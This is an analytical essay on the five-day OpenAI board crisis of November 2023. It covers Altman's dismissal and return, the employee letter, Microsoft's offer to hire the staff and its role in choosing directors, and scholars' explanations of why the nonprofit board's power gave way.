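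Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the board was violating its fiduciary duty because "it cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission."

Toner's answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's documents. The board's duty was to humanity, and a company can become dangerous enough that humanity would be better off without it. But she had not shown that OpenAI was such a company, and the board had accused its chief executive of a lack of candor, not the company of being dangerous. Sutskever, who was present, said in his deposition that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". Toner's answer was also a poor thing to say to people the board needed to keep working, because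 it implied that the directors might accept the loss of everything those people had built.

The executives then gave the board an ultimatum. In the Times reconstruction, they told the directors to resign that night or every executive would leave. In Hagey's version, which may describe a different moment, Murati and the others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. The difference matters because the directors could perhaps have kept the executives by disclosing the memo if an explanation would have satisfied them, but the evidence no longer mattered much if the executives would accept only resignations.

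Most of the executives stayed even though the directors neither explained themselves nor resigned. The resignations that night came from researchers. Pachocki and others offered Altman and Brockman their loyalty, and by Scott's count Pachocki and "a handful of others" resigned. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* instead reports dozens of departures by the end of Friday.

The orders that had worked by then were mostly ones that a few people could complete in minutes by signing a document, publishing a notice or closing an account. The board had much less success when it needed people to keep doing something, such as running a department under a new boss or defending a decision they did not understand. Murati's appointment took effect on Friday, but it also depended on her continued cooperation, because the board had chosen her for her influence over her colleagues and only she could decide how to use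 it.

### The weekend

Just before eight on Saturday morning, less than a day after the board had dismissed Altman, D'Angelo and McCauley called him and asked him to use his influence to help stabilize the company. Customers were considering other suppliers, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers.

More than two dozen of Altman's supporters gathered at his house that day to lobby for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. When Altman posted that he loved OpenAI's employees, she and dozens of others replied with colored hearts.

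The directors began to consider taking Altman back, with conditions. They wanted new board members who could control him, and they proposed Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, whom both sides quickly accepted. The directors also looked for another interim chief executive in case the talks failed.

Sutskever testified that over the weekend the remaining directors also spoke with Anthropic about a proposal for the two companies to merge and for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had made the first approach. He was unhappy with the idea, and said the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify.

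The merger would have faced at least two obstacles on OpenAI's side. The 2019 terms gave Microsoft a veto over mergers, and if those terms still applied, the board could not have completed this one without Microsoft's consent. Employees would also have had to accept leaders from a competitor, a day or two after many of them had refused to accept one of OpenAI's own executives in Altman's place.

By Sunday, 19 November, Altman was confident enough to set his own deadline, saying that everyone would leave unless the board resigned by ten in the morning. He went to OpenAI's office to be there for the announcement of his return, and Brockman came too. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo joined the talks from their homes. They said they were open to Altman's return if the two sides could agree on new directors, but the sides could not agree. Altman's side suggested Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary,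 and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware, among others. The two sides also disagreed about whether Altman should have a seat on the board and whether a law firm should review his conduct.

Murati, still the interim chief executive, meanwhile tried to bring Altman back herself. In text messages that evening, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. An interim chief executive could presumably hire employees, but the bylaws made that power subject to the board, and only the board could reappoint Altman as chief executive. The rehiring therefore had little legal force, but it showed the staff that Murati was on Altman's side.

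Murati also refused to support the board in public. On Sunday the directors issued a statement saying that they stood by their decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it.

Toner and Murati explain this conduct very differently. Toner said Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal. In Toner's view, Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realizing "that she was the wind". Murati had told the directors that she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" their decision, and Toner thought Murati was the person best able to do that.

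Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Sutskever's testimony seems to conflict with hers, because he said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". They could both be telling the truth, since a person can want a difficult boss to change, or even to go, and still conclude that this dismissal would destroy the company. But Murati's request for reasons is a little hard to take entirely at face value, because so many of the reasons had come from her.

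Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked how her meeting with the board was going, she wrote, "Directionally very bad." He asked to join, and she told him the directors did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". The directors had withheld their reasons from her on Thursday, but she told Altman that they had since "walked me through all the reasons" and remained convinced. He asked why they had spent the weekend saying they wanted him back. She replied that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her.

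The directors chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had publicly argued for developing AI slowly and safely. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy" and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She also told Altman that a letter from the employees would not matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi".

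Legally, the board had replaced its chief executive for the second time in three days. Altman left the office, telling Chesky and others that he was going to Microsoft. Shear came to the building that night and called a staff meeting. Employees filled the company's internal chat with middle-finger emojis. About a dozen of the roughly 770 employees attended the meeting, including Sutskever.

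## 19 to 22 November 2023: the staff letter, Microsoft's offer and the settlement

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees did not attend Shear's first meeting on Sunday, 19 November. The next morning, hundreds of employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

### The letter and its signatures

The number of signatures rose during the day, which probably explains why outlets reported different figures. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500, including Murati's. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) put the number at 725 or more out of about 770 employees, about 94% of the staff. The Irish Times, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported the highest figure, 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday.

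The employees wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by how they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They also accused the directors of producing no evidence against Altman, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company. The last charge presumably referred to Toner's answer to the executives on Friday.

The employees' case was mostly about competence. In the passages quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they said that OpenAI's executives had worked "around the clock" with the directors to find a solution and advised them to make way for "a qualified board". Instead, the directors had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. The employees concluded that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

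The threat was a little softer than the headlines suggested. The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign", although they also promised to act "imminently" if the board did not reverse course. Signing was a much smaller step than resigning, and the directors seem to have recognized this. Murati had told Altman on Sunday night that a letter would not sway them, and on Monday they behaved as she had predicted. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the newspaper that the board was prepared to test whether employees would quit.

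Sutskever had also signed the letter, leaving only three directors opposed to Altman's return. They were still a majority of the four-member board and had the legal power to keep him out, but they had lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had started work on an alternative to OpenAI well before the employees wrote their letter. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to "call when done" and told him, "I have one idea."

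At 8:25 that evening Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith wrote that the company's lawyers had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence", and would file the papers when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman answered "kk". GeekWire found the exchange in the court filings.

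Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, a report from the trial, states that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal. Smith's message suggests that Microsoft had still not filed to register it on Saturday night. Even so, Microsoft had a company ready to register only about 32 hours after the news of Altman's dismissal.

On Sunday night, Nadella announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft also promised to hire any other OpenAI employee who wanted to come. In the same statement, Nadella said he looked forward to working with Shear, the chief executive whose staff Microsoft was offering to hire. He had also supported the board's previous appointee on Friday, when he said he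 was committed "to Mira and the team".

Microsoft calculated that taking on the team would cost roughly $25 billion, as Nadella confirmed in a deposition. That would match the employees' pay and their unvested equity, the stakes OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned. It was almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. Split evenly among 770 people, it would have come to about $32 million each, though the real shares would have been very uneven. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial an offer of up to $29 billion. The two figures are compatible if $25 billion was an estimate and $29 billion a ceiling.

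Other companies also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match its researchers' salaries. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI start-up Inflection, posted "Come run with us!" An investor in OpenAI said that competitors were "crawling all over" the staff. But these firms could hire researchers only one at a time, and anyone who accepted would have lost colleagues and probably a good deal of equity. Microsoft made leaving much less of a sacrifice for an ordinary employee. It offered to hire everyone together under Altman and make up the lost equity, and it already had the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models and a license to most of the technology.

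Nadella described the offer as a defensive move. He said in his deposition that "in a world of bad choices" it "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. He gave much the same reason in court, where Courthouse News quoted him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." He had also wanted to prevent Altman and Brockman from founding their own company.

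This is believable, because Microsoft had built its products on OpenAI's models, and rebuilding the laboratory inside Microsoft would have been expensive and slow. Nadella's other explanation is harder to accept. He testified that he had wanted to help the OpenAI board "get control of their own employees" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). An employer does not usually gain control of its staff when its largest investor promises them all jobs, and this offer could calm the employees only by assuring them that they did not need the board.

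Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She also said that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

On Friday Toner had told the executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That reasoning depended on OpenAI's work stopping, or at least scattering, if the company collapsed. After Sunday night, a collapse would probably have meant that the same people continued the same work at Microsoft, where no charter came before the shareholders and no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone. The directors would have kept their legal rights over OpenAI, but it would have had almost no staff. Even a director who was willing to see OpenAI fail for the sake of humanity had little reason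 to want that outcome.

Toner has reason to favor this explanation, because it presents the directors' retreat as a decision about the mission instead of a defeat. But a safety researcher on the staff described very similar reasoning.

### Why employees signed

Rosie Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left at the end of 2024, after the company told her it was dissolving her team. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness against OpenAI. According to a trial report on the website Sarkari Forms, she said she signed a letter supporting Altman because she feared that without him the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. She thought at the time that "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate" was for him to return.

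Campbell signed the demand for the directors' resignation even though she shared their priorities. By Monday she expected Altman to lead most of her colleagues wherever he went, and she preferred that he do it at OpenAI. Microsoft's offer had made it reasonable for her to campaign against the board. After the settlement, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they had replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra.

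Sutskever gave a similar reason for a more dramatic reversal. By Monday he had apologized on social media and signed the letter. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he testified he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He later voted with the rest of the board to reinstate Altman. "It was a Hail Mary," he told the jury, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), using the American football term for a desperate long pass at the end of a game.

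The staff's reaction surprised Sutskever. Hagey wrote that he had expected them to cheer. He testified that he had not expected cheering, but had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". The one director who saw the employees every day had seriously misjudged them. People familiar with the situation said that staff increasingly pressed him over the weekend to change sides.

Sutskever had supported Altman's dismissal on the assumption that OpenAI would survive it. His explanation for his change of position was entirely about what would happen to the company, and the change does not mean that he had come to trust Altman. He had learned nothing over the weekend that contradicted his memo.

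Musk's lawyer suspected another motive and asked in the deposition, which *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces in part, whether Sutskever had worried on the Saturday about losing his equity in OpenAI. "I was not concerned," Sutskever answered. That may be true, but outsiders have no good way to check it. Sutskever's lawyer would not let him say what the equity was worth, but he confirmed that he still held a financial interest in OpenAI in October 2025 and that its value had increased since he left the company.

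The staff as a whole had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to outside investors in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so such a sale may be their only chance for years to cash out. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed as early as the following month. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part expected it to fail or to go ahead at a lower price.

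Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase of employees' shares, was also leading the investors' effort to bring Altman back, so employees who hoped to sell could easily guess which outcome the buyer preferred. After Altman returned, the sale was set to proceed, Nover reported in *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*.

The share sale alone would not explain why 97% of the staff signed the letter. OpenAI had grown quickly, and many newer employees presumably had few shares they could already sell. Microsoft's promise to match unvested equity mattered more to them. Together, the sale and the promise gave nearly everyone a financial reason to oppose the board. Employees would do well if Altman came back and reasonably well if everyone followed him to Microsoft, but their money was at risk if they stayed at OpenAI under Shear.

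But people with no interest in money would also have signed if they reasoned as Campbell did, so the signatures are weak evidence of why employees wanted Altman back. Some admired him, while others had hardly met him but were alarmed that the directors would not explain themselves. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." This account is second-hand, although it fits what is known of Altman's weekend.

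The letter also became harder to refuse as more people signed it. By Monday evening only about 23 employees had not signed, and they might be working for Altman again by the end of the week. Campbell and Sutskever both described the decision to sign as a response to what they expected everyone else to do. If 700 colleagues left, an employee would save nothing by staying. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board settled first.

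### Choosing directors by text message

On Monday the directors faced pressure from outside OpenAI too. Customers who wanted a second supplier contacted Anthropic and another AI company, Cohere. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear, less than a day into the job, to quit. Venture capital firms were considering a lawsuit to force the board to reverse its decision, and one person at a fund said it could come "as soon as tomorrow". Their grounds for suing were not obvious, since OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing that the charter came before their returns.

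Late that night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told the staff in a memo that "intense discussions" would resume in the morning "when everyone's had a little more sleep". By then the main question was who would sit on the next board. Altman was negotiating with the directors through Shear and others, and on Tuesday he consulted Microsoft about the candidates.

Altman first asked Nadella and Kevin Scott for a call, promising "a positive update, ish". He later wrote that the prospects for a board of five were "reasonably positive". Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was confirmed, but the other places were "still up in air". Altman then named someone and asked whether Nadella would accept that person.

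"No," Nadella wrote. Scott added a "strong no", and then "Strong strong no."

The first public version of these messages had the candidates' names blacked out. An unredacted version came out during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, and GeekWire identified Scott's "strong, strong no" as Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella also ruled out Bing Gordon, a video game industry veteran who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Scott had suggested Gordon, apparently without thinking of the Amazon connection.

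Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. That is a normal concern for a large investor. A nonprofit might share it to some extent, because a director close to Google would see OpenAI's confidential plans. But the interest Nadella cited was Microsoft's, and Altman's own side had proposed Greene to the directors over the weekend.

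The Microsoft executives also suggested several candidates. Nadella put forward Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith recommended a former Disney television executive as "solid, thoughtful, calm" and a former head of marketing at Netflix as "incredibly smart, firm, practical". Scott went through a longer list that included the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also offered to leave Microsoft for six months and take the role himself, though he said he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave the message a thumbs down.

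Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board came from AI safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". The old board had done a lot to give him the impression that safety was not the problem. He testified that its members never gave him a specific reason for the dismissal beyond the public phrase about candor, so he had not learned from them about the disputed safety reviews. The problem he could see was that OpenAI was about to lose its staff, and he was choosing directors to fix that.

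By evening the proposed board had shrunk from five seats to three. Altman suggested Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal.

Smith did not like the plan and called it "too risky". "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote. He thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial". The board would have three members, so two votes could dismiss Altman. D'Angelo had already voted to do so once, and if he and Taylor disagreed in future, Summers would decide.

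Altman seems to have accepted the point, but said he would take the deal anyway, given his conversations with Summers and the position they were in. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and then, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

### How much say Microsoft had

At the trial, Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had begun the discussions to get his opinion, which the board could have ignored, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, described the same messages to reporters as "a fully for-profit, giant corporation essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit".

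The messages support Nadella's account of who started the exchange. Altman asked the questions, at a time when he had no job at OpenAI and was negotiating against its directors. The directors were also free to ignore the answers, since only they could elect new board members.

Toberoff's version overstates Microsoft's role in choosing the board. If Microsoft had been choosing, it would probably have picked some of its own candidates, but none of them was among the first three directors. Summers joined over Smith's objection, D'Angelo had helped dismiss Altman, and the outgoing directors had proposed Taylor on Saturday. The thread also covers only one side of the negotiation. The directors could refuse names too, and nobody has published a similar record of their discussions.

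Still, Nadella's views were hard to disregard. Neither of the people he rejected joined the board, although there may have been other objections to them. Altman asked for Microsoft's consent to the final three before he closed the deal, and afterwards thanked its executives by promising "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". He had little choice, because his leverage over the directors came largely from the jobs that Microsoft was holding open for his colleagues, and Microsoft could withdraw them. Those jobs also meant that Nadella did not need to demand anything from the board, since the directors already knew from his Sunday announcement what would happen if the talks failed.

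The influence lasted beyond that week in one case. Desmond-Hellmann, Nadella's suggestion, joined the board in March 2024.

### The terms

The two sides reached an agreement in principle on the night of 21 November. Altman wrote that he was looking forward to returning "with the new board" and Nadella's support. Nadella called the changes to the board a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". The formal announcement followed on 29 November in a blog post by Altman, which Metz (2023) summarized in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

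Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman rejoined the company, and Murati again became chief technology officer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board.

In exchange, Altman gave way on two points that had held up the talks on Sunday. He agreed to return without his board seat, which he regained in 2024, and he accepted an investigation of his dismissal. A committee of the new board, under Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. This was a risk for Altman, because an unfavorable report would have given the new directors grounds to dismiss him again and evidence to show the staff.

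D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. The employees had called the board's members incompetent and demanded that the board resign, so they did not get everything they had asked for, but they went back to work. For the outgoing directors, D'Angelo offered some protection against a board that would otherwise know of their complaints only from Altman. He had heard Sutskever's allegations and read the memo, and he would have a vote on which directors to add.

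Taylor became chairman. Taylor (2023) wrote that he already had "a full plate of commitments" and intended to step away once the "transitional tasks" were complete, but he was still chairman when he testified in May 2026.

Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, lost his board seat in the settlement, while Altman returned as chief executive. Altman wrote of Sutskever only that the company was "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Sutskever left in May 2024.

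Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, its first representation there. An observer cannot stop the directors from dismissing a chief executive, but can normally attend their meetings and hear their concerns.

The outgoing directors had to put all this into effect themselves. Taylor testified that, technically, the old board appointed the new one.

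## Why the board's legal power did not hold: the explanations offered since 2023

The old board appointed the new one, which is hard to reconcile with the most common explanation of the old board's defeat, that its legal power was empty all along. Commentators offered that explanation before the five-day crisis ended. Since then, law professors and trial witnesses have argued that the power was real but the directors used it badly, that they traded it for concessions, or that the employees were right to stop them. Each explanation implies that certain things happened in November 2023, so the record can support or weaken it.

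### Staff and money that could leave

On Monday, 20 November, while employees were still signing the letter, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* argued that the board had less control in practice than on paper. OpenAI was formally free to use Microsoft's first $1 billion as it saw fit, but it needed more money as its models grew, so Microsoft had leverage for as long as OpenAI kept raising funds.

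Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the nonprofit board "entirely subordinate to Altman", and Altman subordinate to the financial interests that had restored him. It noted that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion, in installments and mostly as cloud computing credits, so Microsoft could presumably still withhold the rest. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

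In the week Altman returned, WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said of the board. He also said that if the board was "fundamentally powerless" to affect OpenAI's behavior, exposing that was probably a good thing.

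The board had the power to fire Altman, so the claim that it could not is wrong if taken literally. If that power had been worthless, he could have kept working on the Friday and giving orders to willing staff, and he would not have needed the directors' agreement to return. Instead he lost his accounts within hours, and Murati's attempt to rehire him on the Sunday failed. By Tuesday Microsoft and about 97% of the staff supported him, but he still had to negotiate his return with a handful of directors.

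A more modest version is still plausible, that the board could remove Altman but could not make the company work without him. If so, its position should have collapsed once the staff had somewhere else to go, and the timing fits. Over the weekend, executives threatened to quit and investors lobbied for Altman, but the directors refused his terms and hired Shear. They settled about two days after Nadella announced that Microsoft would take on Altman and his colleagues. But the staff letter, Sutskever's change of sides and the customers' calls to competitors all came in the same two days, so the timing can't show how much Microsoft's offer contributed.

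The evidence that pressure from staff defeated the board is stronger than the evidence that money did. Nadella publicly promised to continue the partnership under each of the board's appointees, whereas one might expect Microsoft to have threatened to stop its payments or computing if money had decided the matter. The directors knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing, so Microsoft may not have needed to make a threat. But by Toner's account, Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff changed the directors' calculations.

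Mowshowitz applies the idea to the period after the crisis. He thinks Altman now effectively controls OpenAI, and that Altman's old assurance that the board can fire him means little in practice. Brad Smith of Microsoft saw it differently on the night of the settlement, when he warned Altman that Summers would decide his future. No later board is known to have tried to fire Altman, so it is hard to say who is right.

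### A real power, badly used

Nadella blamed the directors, testifying that the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned." He said one of them should have called him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner." Courthouse News reported that he also thought there may have been some "jealousies."

Governance specialists have mostly agreed with him about the execution. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, point out that the directors risked losing hundreds of highly skilled employees. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports that experts blamed poor governance more than the legal advice that witnesses had criticized at the trial. David Shrier of Imperial College Business School, who has sat on the boards of several technology companies,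 told WIRED there had been "a colossal failure of governance". He attributed it partly to how fast ChatGPT had grown, gaining 100 million users in six weeks.

The directors gave no public reasons, had no successor who would defend them, and prepared neither the staff nor Microsoft. Their silence also let other people explain the dismissal. On the Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Shear, whom the directors had just hired, posted that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written that Monday, concluded that such statements all but exonerated Altman. Lightcap had presumably not seen Sutskever's memo, which complained about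 safety reviews, but the directors had, and they left his account mostly uncorrected.

Poor communication was probably not the whole problem, because two people who knew the board's reasons still did not support it. Sutskever wrote the memo, but he signed the letter against the board. Murati supplied much of the evidence, and by Sunday night the directors had taken her through all their reasons, but she was still trying to bring Altman back. By then, both were worried about whether OpenAI would survive.

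Publishing the memo on Monday would therefore probably have changed few people's decision to sign. An explanation at noon on Friday might have had much more effect, because hardly anyone had taken a side by then. The executives asked for one that afternoon, and most of them stayed through the weekend without getting it.

Platformer doubted that even this would have helped. It argued that Altman was popular, that ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" to the staff, and that the board "was never going to win a fight with him", however well it communicated. Platformer was writing in the middle of the crisis, without the evidence that came out later. Mowshowitz, writing in 2025, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman, and that Altman won "because the opposition played badly, not because he played so well." As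 an example of Altman's mistakes, he points out that Altman let three allies leave the board in 2023 without replacing them.

Mowshowitz also thinks that OpenAI could easily have carried on under another chief executive if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. But Altman could make that threat only because so many employees were willing to follow him. Better communication by the directors would have helped the board only if it had made employees less willing to do so.

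Some of the mistakes were also hard for the directors to avoid. If they had sounded out managers or called Nadella in advance, somebody might have warned Altman. The nonprofit had no known staff who could have found out discreetly how employees would react. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that the directors misread the staff and Microsoft because they were so far from the daily work.

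Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority helps explain why the board's legal power did not hold. By November the directors knew a good deal about Altman but very little about what would happen if they removed him. His managers and researchers did know, but they had no reason to volunteer it to a board that was keeping its plans from them. A board in that position can choose the right person to dismiss and still badly misjudge the consequences.

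*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) treats the board's power as real and dangerous. Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's directors "guardians" of a mission and "agents without principals", because investors could not replace them. Critics usually complain that guardians will do too little, and Fried and Reiter quote a paper by Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir that calls their influence "largely symbolic". They reply that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and bringing about the opposite of what the guardians intended.

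Their word "symbolic" is reasonable, since the dismissal nearly emptied the company of staff. They also accept that harm to investors would not by itself prove failure, because a board that sacrificed profit for its mission might be working as intended. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

So their case depends on harm to the mission. Their evidence is that Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later founded competing companies. They write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result." Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI got worse and says most of its strongest alignment researchers left. But he blames Altman, who he says was willing to destroy the company when the board was not.

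These writers largely agree on the outcome but disagree about who caused it. The directors made a decision they were entitled to make, and other people threatened to wreck the company unless they reversed it. Fried and Reiter doubt that "normal directors", appointed by people with money at risk, would have allowed this crisis or a similar one at Ben & Jerry's. They are probably right, but we can't tell from that whether the dismissal was right, because OpenAI's board had a different job. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant "to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, and the paper's acknowledgments thank Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board as part of the settlement.

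### What the directors got for leaving

Toner's testimony suggests that the directors chose to retreat once Microsoft's offer had changed what the mission required. Mowshowitz likewise writes that the board "fell on its sword" to keep Altman and his allies from destroying OpenAI. On this account, the directors still had bargaining power on Tuesday and gave up their seats in exchange for an investigation and a board without Altman.

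If so, Altman should have had to accept terms he had resisted, and he did. Disputes over the investigation and his board seat had held up the talks on Sunday, and on Tuesday he gave way on both.

The directors could no longer run OpenAI, but they could still bargain because the others needed their signatures to avoid starting again somewhere else. If the directors had refused, Microsoft would have had to pay for the staff and rebuild the laboratory, and employees would have lost the share sale, at least for a while. The directors' leverage depended on how much the others would concede to avoid this.

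Refusing to reinstate Altman would have hurt the directors too, because the research would have moved to Microsoft. Since both sides stood to lose, a compromise was always likely. The directors' legal power gave them something to bargain with, but they would probably not have given up three of their four remaining seats if they had been in full control.

The choice of new directors probably mattered more than Altman's absence from the board, because the three people chosen that night would also choose their colleagues and successors. How much the investigation mattered depended on what those three did with it. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that the investigation was meant to evaluate both Altman's performance and the old board's reasons for firing him. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), written while the investigation was under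 way, said it was unclear whether the public would ever see the report.

A successful trade should have left Altman under closer supervision than before. For a few months it did, at least formally, but by March 2024 he had regained his board seat and was still chief executive. That could mean the new directors examined the complaints and in good faith found them insufficient, or that the old ones had accepted a promise they could no longer enforce. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explains that the structure protects OpenAI's charitable purposes only as far as directors exercise their duties. The departing directors could insist on an investigation, but they could not control how their successors interpreted its findings.

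The bargaining is poorly documented, partly because of how the evidence became public. The text messages from that Tuesday came out in Musk's lawsuit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that they returned to Altman's dismissal in their closing arguments.

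Lawyers with that aim had reason to look for evidence that Altman lied and that Microsoft had too much influence, and the public record contains a lot of both. They had much less reason to show which names the directors refused, or what the directors asked for and did not get. OpenAI's lawyers also had little reason to show this, because their client was defending the outcome. The documents may all be genuine and still make Altman and Microsoft look more active, and the directors more passive, than they were.

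### The staff as a check on the board

Hwang and Lund (2025) defend the employees. They argue that although nonprofits have no shareholders to discipline the people in charge, a sincere purpose attracts employees who will enforce it themselves. OpenAI had used its mission to recruit people from better-paid jobs at Facebook and Google. In November 2023, Hwang and Lund argue, those people acted as "a check against misguided board action".

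They think the action was misguided because they attribute the dismissal to personal quarrels, such as Sutskever's resentment of a colleague's promotion and the dispute over Toner's paper. They write that the directors' move was "justified by little more than their bruised egos". This explanation was already doubtful when the article appeared in December 2025, because Hagey had published several of the allegations about safety reviews that March. Sworn testimony has since supported some of them.

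Even if the directors had good reasons, the employees could still have been right to resist, because nobody had told them what those reasons were. But their not knowing also weakens the description of the letter as a check, because people who check a decision need to know enough to judge it. The staff knew the models and the business far better than the outside directors did, but most had not seen the memo about Altman, whose return they were demanding.

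*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a less flattering account of the employees, calling them and Microsoft "superstakeholders", parties that a company cannot do without and that also own a share of its future profits. OpenAI's founders had tried to keep the profit motive out by giving shareholders no vote, but they then paid employees and Microsoft partly in equity. This brought that motive back through those who, unlike ordinary shareholders, could cripple the company by leaving.

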